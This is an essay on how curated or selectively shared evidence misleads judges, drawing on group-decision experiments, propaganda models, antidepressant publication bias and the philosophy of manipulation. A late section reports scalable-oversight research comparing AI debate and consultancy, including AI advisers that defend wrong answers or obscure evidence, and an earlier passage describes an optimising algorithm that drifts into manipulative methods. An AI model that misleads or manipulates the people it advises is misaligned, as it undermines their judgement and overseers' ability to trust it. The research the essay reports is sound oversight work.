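Judges who start with different evidence could pool it by talking, but they often talk mainly about the evidence they already share. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, showed this with students who read about three candidates for student president and then chose one in groups of four. Candidate A counted as the best because his full profile had the most facts that other students had rated as good.

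In one version of the experiment, Stasser and Titus divided candidate A's good points and candidate B's bad points among the four members. Everyone read all of A's bad points and all of B's good ones.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 8 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 4 bad |
| What each member read | 2 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 1 bad |

Each member had reason to prefer B, although the group together had all the facts needed to see that A was better. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. When information was divided in a way that made A look worse, groups tended to choose the candidate most members had favoured at the start. Memory tests before and after discussion suggested that it had preserved members' distorted picture of the candidates.

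Stasser and Titus explain this partly by probability. Suppose anyone who knows a fact has a 30 per cent chance of bringing it up. A fact that only one member knows has a 30 per cent chance of entering the discussion, but a fact that all four know has a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁴). People also more easily remember facts that support their current preference, and feel they ought to argue for it. In this case the widely known facts and the members' preferences both favoured B.

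Groups neglect the facts that could improve their decisions. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to identify which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts everyone had read, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. *Quality of group decisions by board members* cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, which found that groups often fail to share individual members' specialist information.

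The manager could give each colleague a different part of the file, but she would lose much of the benefit if they met and discussed only the pages they had in common. Any votes they cast after that meeting would depend on much the same evidence, even though they had read different things.

### Misleading policymakers with genuine studies

Judges with good sources of their own can also be misled by a source that reaches all of them. In 1954 the American tobacco industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet drawing attention to research that suited the industry. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this tactic under the name selective sharing.

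We can picture the scientists in the model as comparing two treatments. The old one works half the time. The new one is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is slightly better or slightly worse. They start with random levels of confidence that it is better. In each round, those who favour the new treatment test it on a fixed number of patients, while the others use the old one and learn nothing new. Everyone then applies Bayes' rule to their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to. A run ends when all are nearly certain that the new treatment is better or all have given up on it.

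Policymakers do no research. Their confidence in the new treatment starts at an average of 25 per cent, and each follows some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and sends all the policymakers only the results that favour the old treatment. She invents no results and has no influence on the scientists. The policymakers update on the studies she sends as if nobody had selected them.

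Weatherall and colleagues averaged over a thousand runs for each setting, leaving out those where the scientists got the answer wrong. These were never more than a tenth of the runs. Without the propagandist, policymakers' beliefs lagged slightly behind the scientists'. When she was added, policymakers became almost certain of the wrong answer under many settings, while the scientists became almost certain of the right one.

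#### Why a few honest failures are enough

In one setting, twenty scientists run studies of ten patients each, and a new treatment works 55 per cent of the time. If the alternative is that it works 45 per cent of the time, each success multiplies a policymaker's odds in favour of the treatment by 55/45, and each failure divides them by the same amount. He therefore needs to know only how many more successes than failures he has heard about.

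The average study has one more success than failure, so each scientist he follows gives him a net gain of one success per round. But about 26 per cent of studies have more failures than successes by chance, with an average of three more. If all twenty scientists are testing the new treatment, the propagandist can show him about five such studies a round, which together have about 16 more failures than successes. He would have to follow at least sixteen of the twenty scientists for their results to outweigh hers.

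Some of the informed party's influence comes from repetition, since a policymaker may hear about the same failed study from a scientist and then from her. When Weatherall and colleagues stopped policymakers from counting a study twice, her influence shrank but the pattern remained. In this example, the policymaker would need to follow nine scientists instead of sixteen.

The same arithmetic explains what helps her most:

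- **Small studies.** With a hundred patients per study, each scientist contributes ten points a round, while the propagandist still takes away only about 16. Following two scientists is then enough.
- **Small differences between the treatments.** If the new treatment worked 70 per cent of the time, only about 5 per cent of ten-patient studies would go the wrong way.
- **Many scientists whom the policymaker doesn't follow.** A policymaker who follows ten scientists gains ten points a round. The propagandist takes away about 8 if there are ten scientists in all, but about 40 if there are fifty.

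The length of the debate also matters. Earlier work with similar models found that scientists often do better when they share results with fewer colleagues, because they are less likely to settle too soon on a wrong answer. But if the propagandist takes away more points than the scientists provide, each extra round of debate leaves policymakers further from the truth.

The informed party could also run her own studies and publish only the failures. Weatherall and colleagues find that she should make each study as small as possible. If she can afford a thousand patients, she could run a thousand one-patient studies and publish the 450 or so in which the treatment failed. But passing on other people's results is cheaper, and often works better when there are many scientists and the question is difficult.

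A journalist who wants to be fair can have a similar but weaker effect. In another version of the model, policymakers hear only from a journalist who reports one randomly chosen study from each side in every round. They still move towards the truth, because the favourable studies are slightly stronger on average, but more slowly. With ten-patient studies and a 55 per cent success rate, one study from each side is worth about half a point in total, compared with two points for two studies picked at random.

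#### What the policymakers could have inferred

Suppose the propagandist sends a policymaker five studies with a total of 17 successes and 33 failures. Taken at face value, these studies give odds of about 25:1 that the new treatment is worse.

If he knows that there were twenty studies and that she sends every unfavourable one, he can infer that the fifteen she did not send were not unfavourable. A ten-patient study has a 74 per cent chance of not being unfavourable if the new treatment is better, and a 50 per cent chance if it is worse. Fifteen such results favour the new treatment by about 400:1, and adding the five studies he has seen reduces this to about 16:1. He therefore draws the opposite conclusion from the same five studies, as the judge did when he learned that a speaker reports every head.

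Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers might adjust their reasoning in this way, but did not model this. Real policymakers seldom know how many studies exist, and they may not recognise a propagandist who is also a respected scientist. Cruder forms of suspicion are also risky, since O'Connor and Weatherall found in earlier work that some reasonable-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided.

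In the model, selective sharing can make public belief diverge from scientific opinion without any fraud. The model can't show how much of the delay in regulating tobacco came from this tactic, since the industry also had political influence and smoking was common even among doctors and legislators. For historical evidence, Weatherall and colleagues rely on Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who used the tobacco companies' own documents to show that the strategy was deliberate.

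## Whether curation without intent is control over what others believe

The tobacco industry's committee wanted to change what doctors thought about smoking, but a lot of curation is done without any such aim. The manager might search her inbox for the supplier's name and print the first twelve results, without caring whether her colleague recommends renewal. But if the warehouse staff report late deliveries by phone, her search will turn up few complaints, and he may recommend renewal just as he would have if she had deliberately removed them.

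She determined everything he read, though she meant no harm. Unintended curation like hers can change what a judge believes, but whether it wrongs him and whether it gives her control over him are separate questions. There is good evidence that it changes beliefs. The other two questions are harder, and measuring how much his beliefs changed would not settle them.

### The same inference whatever the motive

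When the speaker who reports every head named only flips 4, 6 and 9, the right probability of a heads-biased coin was 0.06. It would still be 0.06 if the same three flips came from the log of a faulty sensor that records heads but misses tails. Bayes' rule uses the probability of getting this report in each state of the world, and the motive behind the report is not an input. The program in Enke's experiment had no goal either, and many participants got the average wrong.

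Motive matters indirectly, because it helps the judge guess the reporting rule. Suppose the manager's search catches about half of all complaints, whatever they are about. If the folder contains four, her colleague can estimate that there were about eight. But if she removed complaints until four were left, he would find four whether there had been eight or eighty. She could also change her method once she noticed that he was allowing for it. An accidental filter is therefore often easier to correct for once the judge knows about it, but he is less likely to look for one because nobody has an obvious reason to mislead him.

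### Building a case without noticing

People can also select evidence without realising it. In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research, Nickerson (1998) contrasts a lawyer, who deliberately builds a one-sided case because that is her job, with confirmation bias, which psychologists usually use to mean "unwitting selectivity in the acquisition and use of evidence". He admits that the line between the two is hard to draw in practice, and notes that people select evidence unwittingly even when they have no stake in the answer.

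One of his examples is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The experimenter has a secret rule for sets of three numbers and says that 2-4-6 fits it. Participants try to work out the rule by proposing other sets and hearing whether each one fits. Many guess that the rule is "successive even numbers" and then propose only sets like 8-10-12. If the real rule is "numbers increasing in size", the experimenter says yes to every one of these.

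A participant might hand his notes to a friend after ten such tests. They contain ten true results, all consistent with his theory, and he has left nothing out. But each yes was certain under either rule, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the ten results together give the friend no evidence about which rule is right. A single test of 3-5-7 would have settled the question, because that set fits only one of the rules.

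Asking to see everything wouldn't help the friend, because nobody ran the test that would have exposed the mistake. This differs from a manager leaving complaints out of a folder, where the missing evidence still exists somewhere.

Other studies that Nickerson reviews suggest how a sincere person's bias might reach other people. Deanna Kuhn found that participants often remembered evidence as more consistent with their theories than it was, so an honest summary from memory could be slanted. In a mock trial, participants who used the evidence selectively to build one account of events were more confident than those who tried to weigh both sides. Jonathan Baron found that many people rated one-sided arguments higher than two-sided ones. If these findings hold generally, someone who has unwittingly built a one-sided case may sound surer than a more balanced colleague, and listeners may prefer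 her argument.

People sometimes show the bias even though they are able to avoid it. In one study, participants gave reasons against their own view only when researchers explicitly asked for them. Enke's one-line hint about the hidden numbers helped in a similar way.

### Trials that never reached the journals

When people have different hunches, their biases may partly cancel out, but they won't if everybody prefers the same kind of result. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal coined the term "file drawer problem" for researchers' tendency to publish positive results much more readily than negative ones. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes Rosenthal's worst case, in which the journals are full of the 5 per cent of studies that found an effect by chance.

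Selective publication is usually hard to measure because nobody knows what went unpublished. Antidepressants are an exception. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. It must say in advance how it will analyse the results, then report them as planned, with the raw data. The FDA therefore sees nearly all the trials, while doctors see the ones published in journals.

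Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared published results with the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

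The FDA judged 51 per cent of the trials positive. Someone who read only the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94 per cent) seemed positive.

The drugs also looked more effective than they were. Turner and colleagues measured effectiveness as the gap between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, in standard deviations (a measure of how much patients vary). The gap was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third more. All twelve drugs looked better in the journals, by 11 to 69 per cent.

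Unpublished trials explain a little over half of this difference. For the published trials alone, the FDA's data gave an effect of 0.37, so leaving out the unpublished ones raised the figure by 0.06. The remaining 0.04 came from how the articles reported the trials they covered. Eleven articles covered trials that had failed on the outcome they were designed to test, and presented a different, positive result as the main one. Nine of the eleven left out the planned outcome.

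A doctor who knew these figures could correct for them. If a journal reported a trial as positive, there was a 77 per cent chance (37 out of 48) that the FDA had agreed. If a registered trial was never published, there was a 96 per cent chance (22 out of 23) that the FDA hadn't considered it positive. A missing article was therefore stronger evidence than a positive one, but a doctor reading journals had no way to notice that it was missing.

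Turner and colleagues couldn't tell who was responsible for the disappointing trials going unpublished. Authors and companies might not have submitted them, editors and reviewers might have rejected them, or both might have happened. The unpublished trials weren't noticeably smaller than the others, so size doesn't explain why they were missing. Some people may have buried results on purpose, and others may just have put off writing up a dull study. Either way, a doctor who trusted the journals would have overestimated how well the drugs worked by the same amount.

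In a follow-up study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. By then, medical journals and American law had introduced new requirements to register trials and report their results. Journals reported all 15 positive trials in line with the FDA's verdict, and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the older drugs). The average effect was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data, a gap of 0.05, down from 0.10 for the older drugs. The relative improvement was smaller, since the journals still overstated the effect by about a fifth.

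Turner and colleagues caution that this is a small number of trials of one type of drug, and the averages hide large differences. For vilazodone, one of the four drugs, both positive trials reached the journals but none of the five negative ones did.

### A slanted field of honest researchers

Publishing every trial wouldn't remove every bias of this kind. In *Experimentation by industrial selection*, Holman and Bruner use the history of medicine and a formal model to argue that industry funding can bias a scientific community without corrupting any of its members. Their argument assumes that researchers use a variety of methods and that the profession rewards merit.

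For example, suppose half the researchers in a field test a drug with a lenient method, and 60 per cent of their studies favour it. The other half use a strict method, and 20 per cent of their studies favour it. If everyone publishes equally often, 40 per cent of published studies favour the drug.

A company then funds the researchers who use the lenient method, and they publish twice as many studies as before. Universities hire on merit, which they judge by publications, so in the next generation twice as many researchers use the lenient method as the strict one. After three generations, eight researchers in nine use the lenient method. They still publish twice as much as the others, so about 58 per cent of studies of the same drug now favour it.

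Nobody in this example has altered a result or hidden one. Each researcher uses the method she believes in, and each university hires the most productive candidate. Even a judge who reads every study will get a slanted picture, like the friend with the ten number tests. He would also have to ask how the researchers got their positions.

A company that funds research may intend to raise the share of favourable studies, or it may just renew the grants of people whose results it likes, without having thought about methods. The share would rise in either case.

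### Whether the judge has a complaint

Philosophers usually discuss wrongful influence short of force as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that even a purely informative message might manipulate people through the choice of what it includes. For example, nutrition labels might lead shoppers to choose food for health instead of taste. Whether a message can manipulate people by accident depends on whether manipulation requires intent.

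Many definitions of manipulation require intent. The entry quotes Moti Gorin, for whom manipulation "deliberately fails to track reasons", and Massimo Renzo, for whom it means intentionally interfering with someone's efforts to respond to the reasons he has. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes an influential account by Robert Noggle in which the manipulator also influences people's attitudes intentionally. On these views, the manager with the inbox search hasn't manipulated anyone, and neither has a researcher who never got round to writing up a failed trial.

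Others think manipulation requires less than an intent to manipulate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate someone by wanting something from them and being reckless about how to get it. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she feels neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty. Joan does not consciously intend this, but it seems fair to call her behaviour manipulative. A defender of the intent requirement can deny that it is. It is harder to deny that young children manipulate their parents, which they often seem to do before they are capable of complicated plans.

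Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, replaces the intention to mislead with carelessness. On his definition, someone acts manipulatively when two conditions hold:

- She aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
- She disregards whether that method will reveal to him any reasons he may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

She may care a great deal about whether he has such reasons. A parent who tricks a child into eating vegetables knows that vegetables are good for him, but she chose the trick because it works, and she would have been just as happy with it if it taught him nothing. Klenk doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition, and he suspects that cases like this are often fine. He later renames the feature "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "carelessness" wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy.

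Klenk's account covers some curation that nobody designed to mislead. If the manager wants the contract renewed, and prints the first twelve emails because that is the quickest way to get a signature, she meets both conditions, even though she hasn't picked any email for its content. But if she has no preference about the contract, she isn't aiming at a particular verdict, so she doesn't meet the first condition. Her colleague reads the same folder and makes the same mistake in both cases. Klenk accepts this kind of result, saying in a footnote that it doesn't seem right to count unintentional hidden influence as manipulation.

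His definition also barely covers side effects. Suppose an online platform selects whatever keeps people reading, and this leaves them with a lopsided view of an election. The owners may be careless about whether people have good reasons to keep reading, but they weren't trying to produce any view of the election, so the definition doesn't apply to the change in people's beliefs about it.

Klenk and Noggle disagree about what counts as manipulation, but a judge can have a complaint even if no one manipulated him. A pharmacist who hands over the wrong bottle has wronged her customer if she skipped a routine check, whatever she intended. Two views in the encyclopedia entry fit this idea. Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some other right. Patricia Greenspan suggests that it is wrong when it violates the terms of the two people's relationship.

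On that approach, it matters what the judge was entitled to expect. The manager asked for an independent opinion, so her colleague could reasonably assume that she had given him a fair sample or would tell him if she hadn't. A stranger who recommends a restaurant has no duty to describe the alternatives. It also matters what the curator could have foreseen. An editor who turned down one dull manuscript could hardly have known how the rejection would affect doctors' view of a whole class of drugs. A company with five failed trials of its own product was much better placed to know.

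### If somebody has to choose

One defence of almost any curator is that selection is unavoidable. A surgeon, for example, can describe an operation's risks as a 90 per cent chance of survival or a 10 per cent chance of death, and even if he gives both figures, he must put one first. Some people conclude that he does nothing wrong by choosing the version that leads patients to the decision he thinks best.

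The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this question with an example set on a crowded underground train, where passengers can't help bumping into one another. Jones and a rival candidate are in the same carriage, on their way to a job interview. Jones takes the opportunity to bump his rival out of the door just as it closes. Somebody was bound to bump the rival, but that doesn't excuse Jones.

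The person in the story exploits the crowding on purpose, so the story doesn't show that accidental bumps are wrong. But we expect passengers in a packed carriage to try not to bump each other. Similarly, a manager who can't avoid choosing can still think about what her search is likely to miss.

The defence does show that a useful notion of control must require more than affecting someone's beliefs by selecting what to tell them. Otherwise, everyone who ever answered a question would control the person who asked it.

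### Power without a plan

One possible account of control comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy (unrelated to the American party). It holds that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in his choices at will, a condition it calls *domination*. A slave whose kind master leaves him alone is still unfree, because the master could change his mind.

The idea also applies to belief. Suppose the manager has the only copy of the supplier's file and is always scrupulous in choosing what to share from it. Her colleague's opinions are as accurate as they could be, but only because she is honest. If she stopped being honest, his opinions would change and he might never find out why. On the republican view, she has power over what he believes, even if she has never misused it or thought about it.

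In epistemic paternalism, the informed party uses this power for the other person's benefit. Suppose the manager discovers that a rival supplier forged two of the complaint letters. She thinks they would sway her colleague even if she warned him, so she removes them without telling him. He then reaches a more accurate verdict than he would have with the full file.

She meant well and her colleague's beliefs improved, but she had more control over him than she did with the inbox search, which made his beliefs worse. Renzo says of manipulating someone for their own benefit that "I am still imposing my end on you", and the same seems true here, because she decided which facts her colleague could handle. So we can't measure control by how far a judge's beliefs are from the truth.

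The difficulty with the republican view is that nearly every informed party has some power of this kind. A neighbour who knows a little more than we do about the local school could choose what to tell us and what to leave out. To say anything useful about a particular case, we need to know how much power the informed party has.

### How much depends on the curator

We can estimate the informed party's influence on the judge's belief by asking how much that belief would have changed if the informed party had chosen differently. Suppose ten flips of a coin gave five heads and five tails, so the full record supports a probability of 0.50 that the coin favours heads. The informed party shows the judge three of the ten flips.

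| What the judge has to go on | His probability if she shows three tails | His probability if she shows three heads |
|---|---|---|
| Only her report, taken at face value | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Her report, plus six other flips he watched himself (five heads and a tail) | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Her report, and the knowledge that she went looking for three of that kind | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Her report, and the other seven flips, which he can demand to see | 0.50 | 0.50 |

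In the top row, she can lead him to almost any belief she likes. In each of the other rows, he has something that narrows that range: a source of his own, knowledge of the reporting rule, or the means to challenge her selection. With his own six flips, he would bet on heads whatever she showed him. The range doesn't depend on her motives or on whether she has thought about it.

The antidepressant trials allow a rough comparison of this sort, because the same companies supplied evidence to both the FDA and doctors. The FDA received the results of all the trials that Turner and colleagues counted, so a company's decision about whether to publish a trial couldn't change the FDA's verdict on it. Doctors relied on the journals, so a decision not to publish could change what they thought of the drug.

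In principle, doctors had another source, the FDA's own reviews. Turner and colleagues obtained them, but for eight of the twelve drugs they had to borrow printed copies from colleagues who had used the Freedom of Information Act. An alternative source doesn't make a judge much less dependent on the informed party if a busy person would never get hold of it.

Several sources may not be enough either, if they all leave out the same thing. Suppose the colleague asks around about the supplier and hears no complaints. He thinks there is an even chance of a serious problem, and a 90 per cent chance that he would have heard about it if there were one. Hearing nothing should then lower his probability of a problem to about 9 per cent. But if everyone he asks works in the same department, and there is only a 20 per cent chance that they would have heard about a problem, it should lower it only to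 about 44 per cent. A circle like this, often called a bubble, can form without anyone keeping a critic out, because people tend to talk to those who sit nearby.

Doctors also couldn't see the reporting rule, since journals didn't list the trials they hadn't published. Public trial registries make such gaps easier to notice. In the follow-up by Turner and colleagues, eight of the 15 negative trials are listed with a registry number, and six of those eight appeared in journals in a way that matched the FDA's verdict. Only one of the seven listed without one did. Registries may not be the reason, though, since five of those seven were vilazodone trials, and the difference could partly reflect how that one drug's trials were handled.

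People can know how their information was selected and still be swayed by it. Klenk imagines a moderate Republican called Marianne who knows that her Twitter feed favours posts that stir up emotion, and that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her. She still becomes more resentful of the left. Marianne is fictional, so we can't infer from her case how often this happens, but many of Enke's participants had similar trouble.

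Challenging what someone chose to disclose takes effort as well as a right to ask. When Turner and colleagues couldn't find an article about one of the older trials, they phoned or emailed the company, then sent a certified letter with a deadline for a written reply. A doctor choosing a drug for one patient is unlikely to do this for a trial he has never heard of.

### Control without a controller

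A large effect on beliefs is not always control. In the top row of the coin table, an informed party who picked three flips at random might also leave the judge at 0.89. Her report would have changed his belief a lot without anyone directing the change.

Steering doesn't require a mind, however. A thermostat controls a room's temperature because it measures it and adjusts the heating in response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that similarly tries out different content, notifications and layouts on a digital platform and keeps the ones that increase a target behaviour, such as buying a product or voting for a particular candidate. It could easily settle on methods that nobody chose but that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

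The entry lists several responses. We could say that manipulation doesn't require intent, or that it does and so the algorithm doesn't manipulate. Some philosophers say that such systems manipulate in a looser sense, or that their influence is "manipulation-like". Another option is to call the algorithm manipulative if its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it from working this way. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, limits the discussion to influence that isn't accidental. This limit seems sensible, since the algorithm's influence on voters isn't accidental even if nobody planned the details.

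"Control" fits the algorithm better than "manipulation" because control needs only a target and a way of adjusting towards it. The inbox search has neither, since it returns the same emails whatever the colleague comes to believe. The editors who prefer positive trials are more like the inbox search than the algorithm. Each responds to the manuscript on her desk and doesn't adjust her choices according to what doctors think about antidepressants. Together the editors may have a large influence on medical opinion, though none of them controls that influence.

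A curator's position can change when she learns what her selection does. Suppose the colleague tells the manager that the warehouse reports late deliveries by phone, so her email search missed most of them. The next time the manager needs an opinion on a supplier, she knows which way the search will slant the folder and could easily ask the warehouse for its log. If she prints the first twelve emails again, she can no longer call the result an accident.

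## Arrangements that protect independent judgement

A manager who learns that her email search misses complaints can correct it, but her colleague can't count on her to do so. He or their firm may want an arrangement that works even if she is careless or has a favourite supplier. Options include bringing in someone who wants the opposite verdict, letting the colleague choose what to check, controlling when he receives information, and requiring the manager to say how she chose the documents.

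### Opposed advocates

Courts deal with one-sided evidence by hearing another side, in the hope that each party will supply what the other leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when this works for facts that the parties can prove. A judge may not need competition between the parties if he knows the issues and their interests well and draws the right conclusions from what a party withholds. If he lacks that knowledge or sophistication, competition isn't generally enough, but it can make up for what he lacks if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

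The reason is easiest to see when both parties know the same facts. Suppose the manager wants to renew the contract, a warehouse supervisor wants to drop the supplier, and each has all forty documents. If the manager shows the colleague so many favourable documents that he leans too far towards renewal, the supervisor gains by producing complaints. If the complaints then push him too far the other way, the manager gains by producing more good reports. The colleague doesn't need to work out what either of them is trying to do. But hearing from both doesn't help him if they both want to renew, or if the complaints came by phone and neither has a record of them.

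Limited space can make the arrangement fail even when the advocates are completely opposed. Suppose the coin with a 2/3 or 1/3 chance of heads lands heads seven times in ten tosses. Given the full record, the coin is 94 per cent likely to favour heads. But if one advocate may report only three heads and her opponent only three tails, the judge sees three of each. Even if he knows how they chose, he should stay at 50 per cent, because he learns only that there were between three and seven heads, which is equally likely whichever side the coin favours. The judge will see three of each about 70 per cent of the time.

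Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, ask how an institution should divide space between two advocates when the judge averages whatever he sees. They imagine a panel that presents studies of a policy. One study in five finds an effect of 9 and the rest find 4, so the true average is 5. Supporters and opponents of the policy each hold half of the studies, but the supporters show only 9s and the opponents only 4s. If the panel gives both sides equal space, the judge's average is 6.5.

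Cao and Sun's solution is to give each study a fixed amount of space before anyone knows its result. If its owner withholds it, the space stays empty and can't go to a more convenient study. The supporters can then fill only a fifth of their space, while the opponents fill four-fifths of theirs. The judge sees four times as many 4s as 9s, and his average is 5. This is also where the two sides' pulls on an average of c balance:

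1/5 × (9 − c) = 4/5 × (c − 4), so c = 5

The judge still loses some precision because he sees only half of the studies. By Cao and Sun's formula, the variance of his estimate in this example is 36 per cent higher than if both sides showed everything. The scheme also assumes large pools, and an equal split may be wrong if the two sides' studies come from different populations. If owners can move even a little unused space to their better studies, the panel may be unable to set a split in advance that works whatever the truth is. The paper is purely theoretical and does not test the scheme on real judges.

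In the laboratory, competition has helped judges by leading informed parties to disclose more, but it has not made judges better at interpreting silence. Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, adapted the game in which an informed party can report or hide a number from 1 to 5. Some of her 173 participants played the usual version. In the competitive version, two informed parties each had a number, and the judge guessed both and said which party he preferred. The computer then paid the preferred party with 75 per cent probability and otherwise paid her rival. Judges nearly always preferred a party who reported her number to one who hid it.

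| | One informed party | Two competing parties |
|---|---|---|
| 2s reported | 25% | 41% |
| 3s reported | 71% | 85% |
| 4s reported | 91% | 98% |
| Average hidden number | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| Judges' average guess at a hidden number | 2.29 | 2.23 |

Judges earned more with competition because they had to guess less often. But when they did guess, they were further from the truth, because the hidden numbers were lower and their guesses had barely changed. Sheth had expected judges to be more suspicious of a blank when a rival had reported a number, but the rival's number made no significant difference. Her informed parties competed to be chosen rather than arguing for opposite verdicts, so the findings apply more to rival shops than to rival lawyers.

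Research on how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do compares *debate*, where two systems argue for different answers, with *consultancy*, where one system argues for a single answer. In most of these studies, the consultant's answer is wrong half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people about stories that only the systems could read. People were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent after consultancy and 60 per cent without help. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI judges, which did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Kenton and colleagues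 also say consultancy is probably a weak comparison, because the consultant so often has to defend a wrong answer.

More recent experiments with people also favour debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 correctly 70 per cent of the time after debate and 60 per cent after consultancy. The Brier scores were 0.23 and 0.34, so judges who heard one adviser would have done better by always answering 50 per cent. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debate raised people's accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, while consultancy left it at about 50. Counting several people's separate votes after a debate worked best, and letting them discuss it first added nothing. Results for AI judges are more mixed. Elasky, Nakasako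 and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just noting it. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest AI judges did better when two advisers worked through their disagreement together than when they debated, but stronger judges did slightly worse.

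### Checks that the judge chooses

A judge with only one adviser can try to ignore how persuasive the adviser is and accept a claim only if it passes certain checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes such a protocol for AI advisers. One reason it gives is that, in earlier experiments with a single adviser, the adviser caused many of the judges' mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence.

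Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, work out how a judge should use a single check. Suppose an employer wants to hire a worker only if her scores in two earlier jobs average at least 50 out of 100. Every pair of scores is equally likely. The worker knows both scores and wants the job whatever they are, but the employer has time to call only one former boss.

An employer wants to hire a candidate if her scores from two former bosses average at least 50, but he can ring only one of them. Each score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, independently of the other. If he picks the boss himself and hires her when that score is at least 50, he makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. If he lets her choose the boss and keeps the same standard, he no longer rejects anyone he should hire, but he hires too many people whose other score is low, and he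 is still wrong a quarter of the time. He does best by letting her choose and raising the standard to about 67. He is then wrong one time in six, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better.

The employer should sometimes choose at random which of a worker's claims to check. Suppose the worker has had three earlier jobs, each equally likely to have gone well or badly, and the employer wants someone who did well in at least two. He asks the worker to name two jobs that went well, then tosses a coin to decide which of the two bosses to call. Only a worker who did well in exactly one job can fool him, and that works half the time. The employer is wrong in 3 cases out of 16, compared with 4 out of 16 under the best rule without a coin toss.

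Random checks also limit how often a judge is wrong. If an applicant's case for a job rests on two facts and the judge can check only one, he can keep his error rate to a third or less. If few applicants deserve the job, he can reject everyone. Otherwise, he can check one of the two claims at random. An applicant who doesn't deserve the job must have lied about at least one of them, so he catches her at least half the time.

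In theory, the judge does equally well whether he or the informed party picks the fact he sees, provided he uses the best rule for each case. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) tested this in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*. The informed party held two numbers from 1 to 9 and wanted the judge to believe that the total was high. She made a claim about both numbers, and the judge then saw one of the real ones. Judges earned significantly more than when they had only her claim, but their earnings did not differ significantly according to who picked the number.

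Judges used the evidence differently depending on who chose it. Informed parties almost always chose to show the higher number, and judges then mainly considered whether it was high enough. When judges chose, they checked the lower claim about a third of the time and mainly considered whether the claim they checked was true. Against these informed parties, judges would have done nearly as well as possible by checking the higher claim and accepting only if it was both true and high enough.

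This result may not carry over to a larger pool. With two numbers, the informed party has little room to choose, and the judge knows the other number is probably lower. But if twenty of a mediocre supplier's forty documents are favourable, the manager can always produce a favourable one, while a document her colleague picks at random will be favourable only half the time.

A judge could also become complacent if he is allowed to choose for himself. Burdea and colleagues mention an experiment in which buyers were less sceptical when they could choose among several sellers. One suggested explanation is that choosing gave them an illusion of control. Similarly, a colleague who picks a document from the manager's list may feel that he has checked the whole file, even though she decided what to list.

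### Judging the evidence before the context arrives

Even if the manager's note about the port strike is accurate, her colleague can't judge the delivery dates independently of it once he has read it. Forensic scientists face the same problem when they learn about a case before examining the evidence.

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had already judged, after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17 per cent of their earlier judgements. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* discusses similar work by Itiel Dror and colleagues, in which examiners saw prints they had previously declared a match, along with information suggesting that the match was a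 known mistake. They were then likely to say that the prints didn't match or that they couldn't decide. The same article cites a review that found 29 studies of confirmation bias across 14 forensic disciplines.

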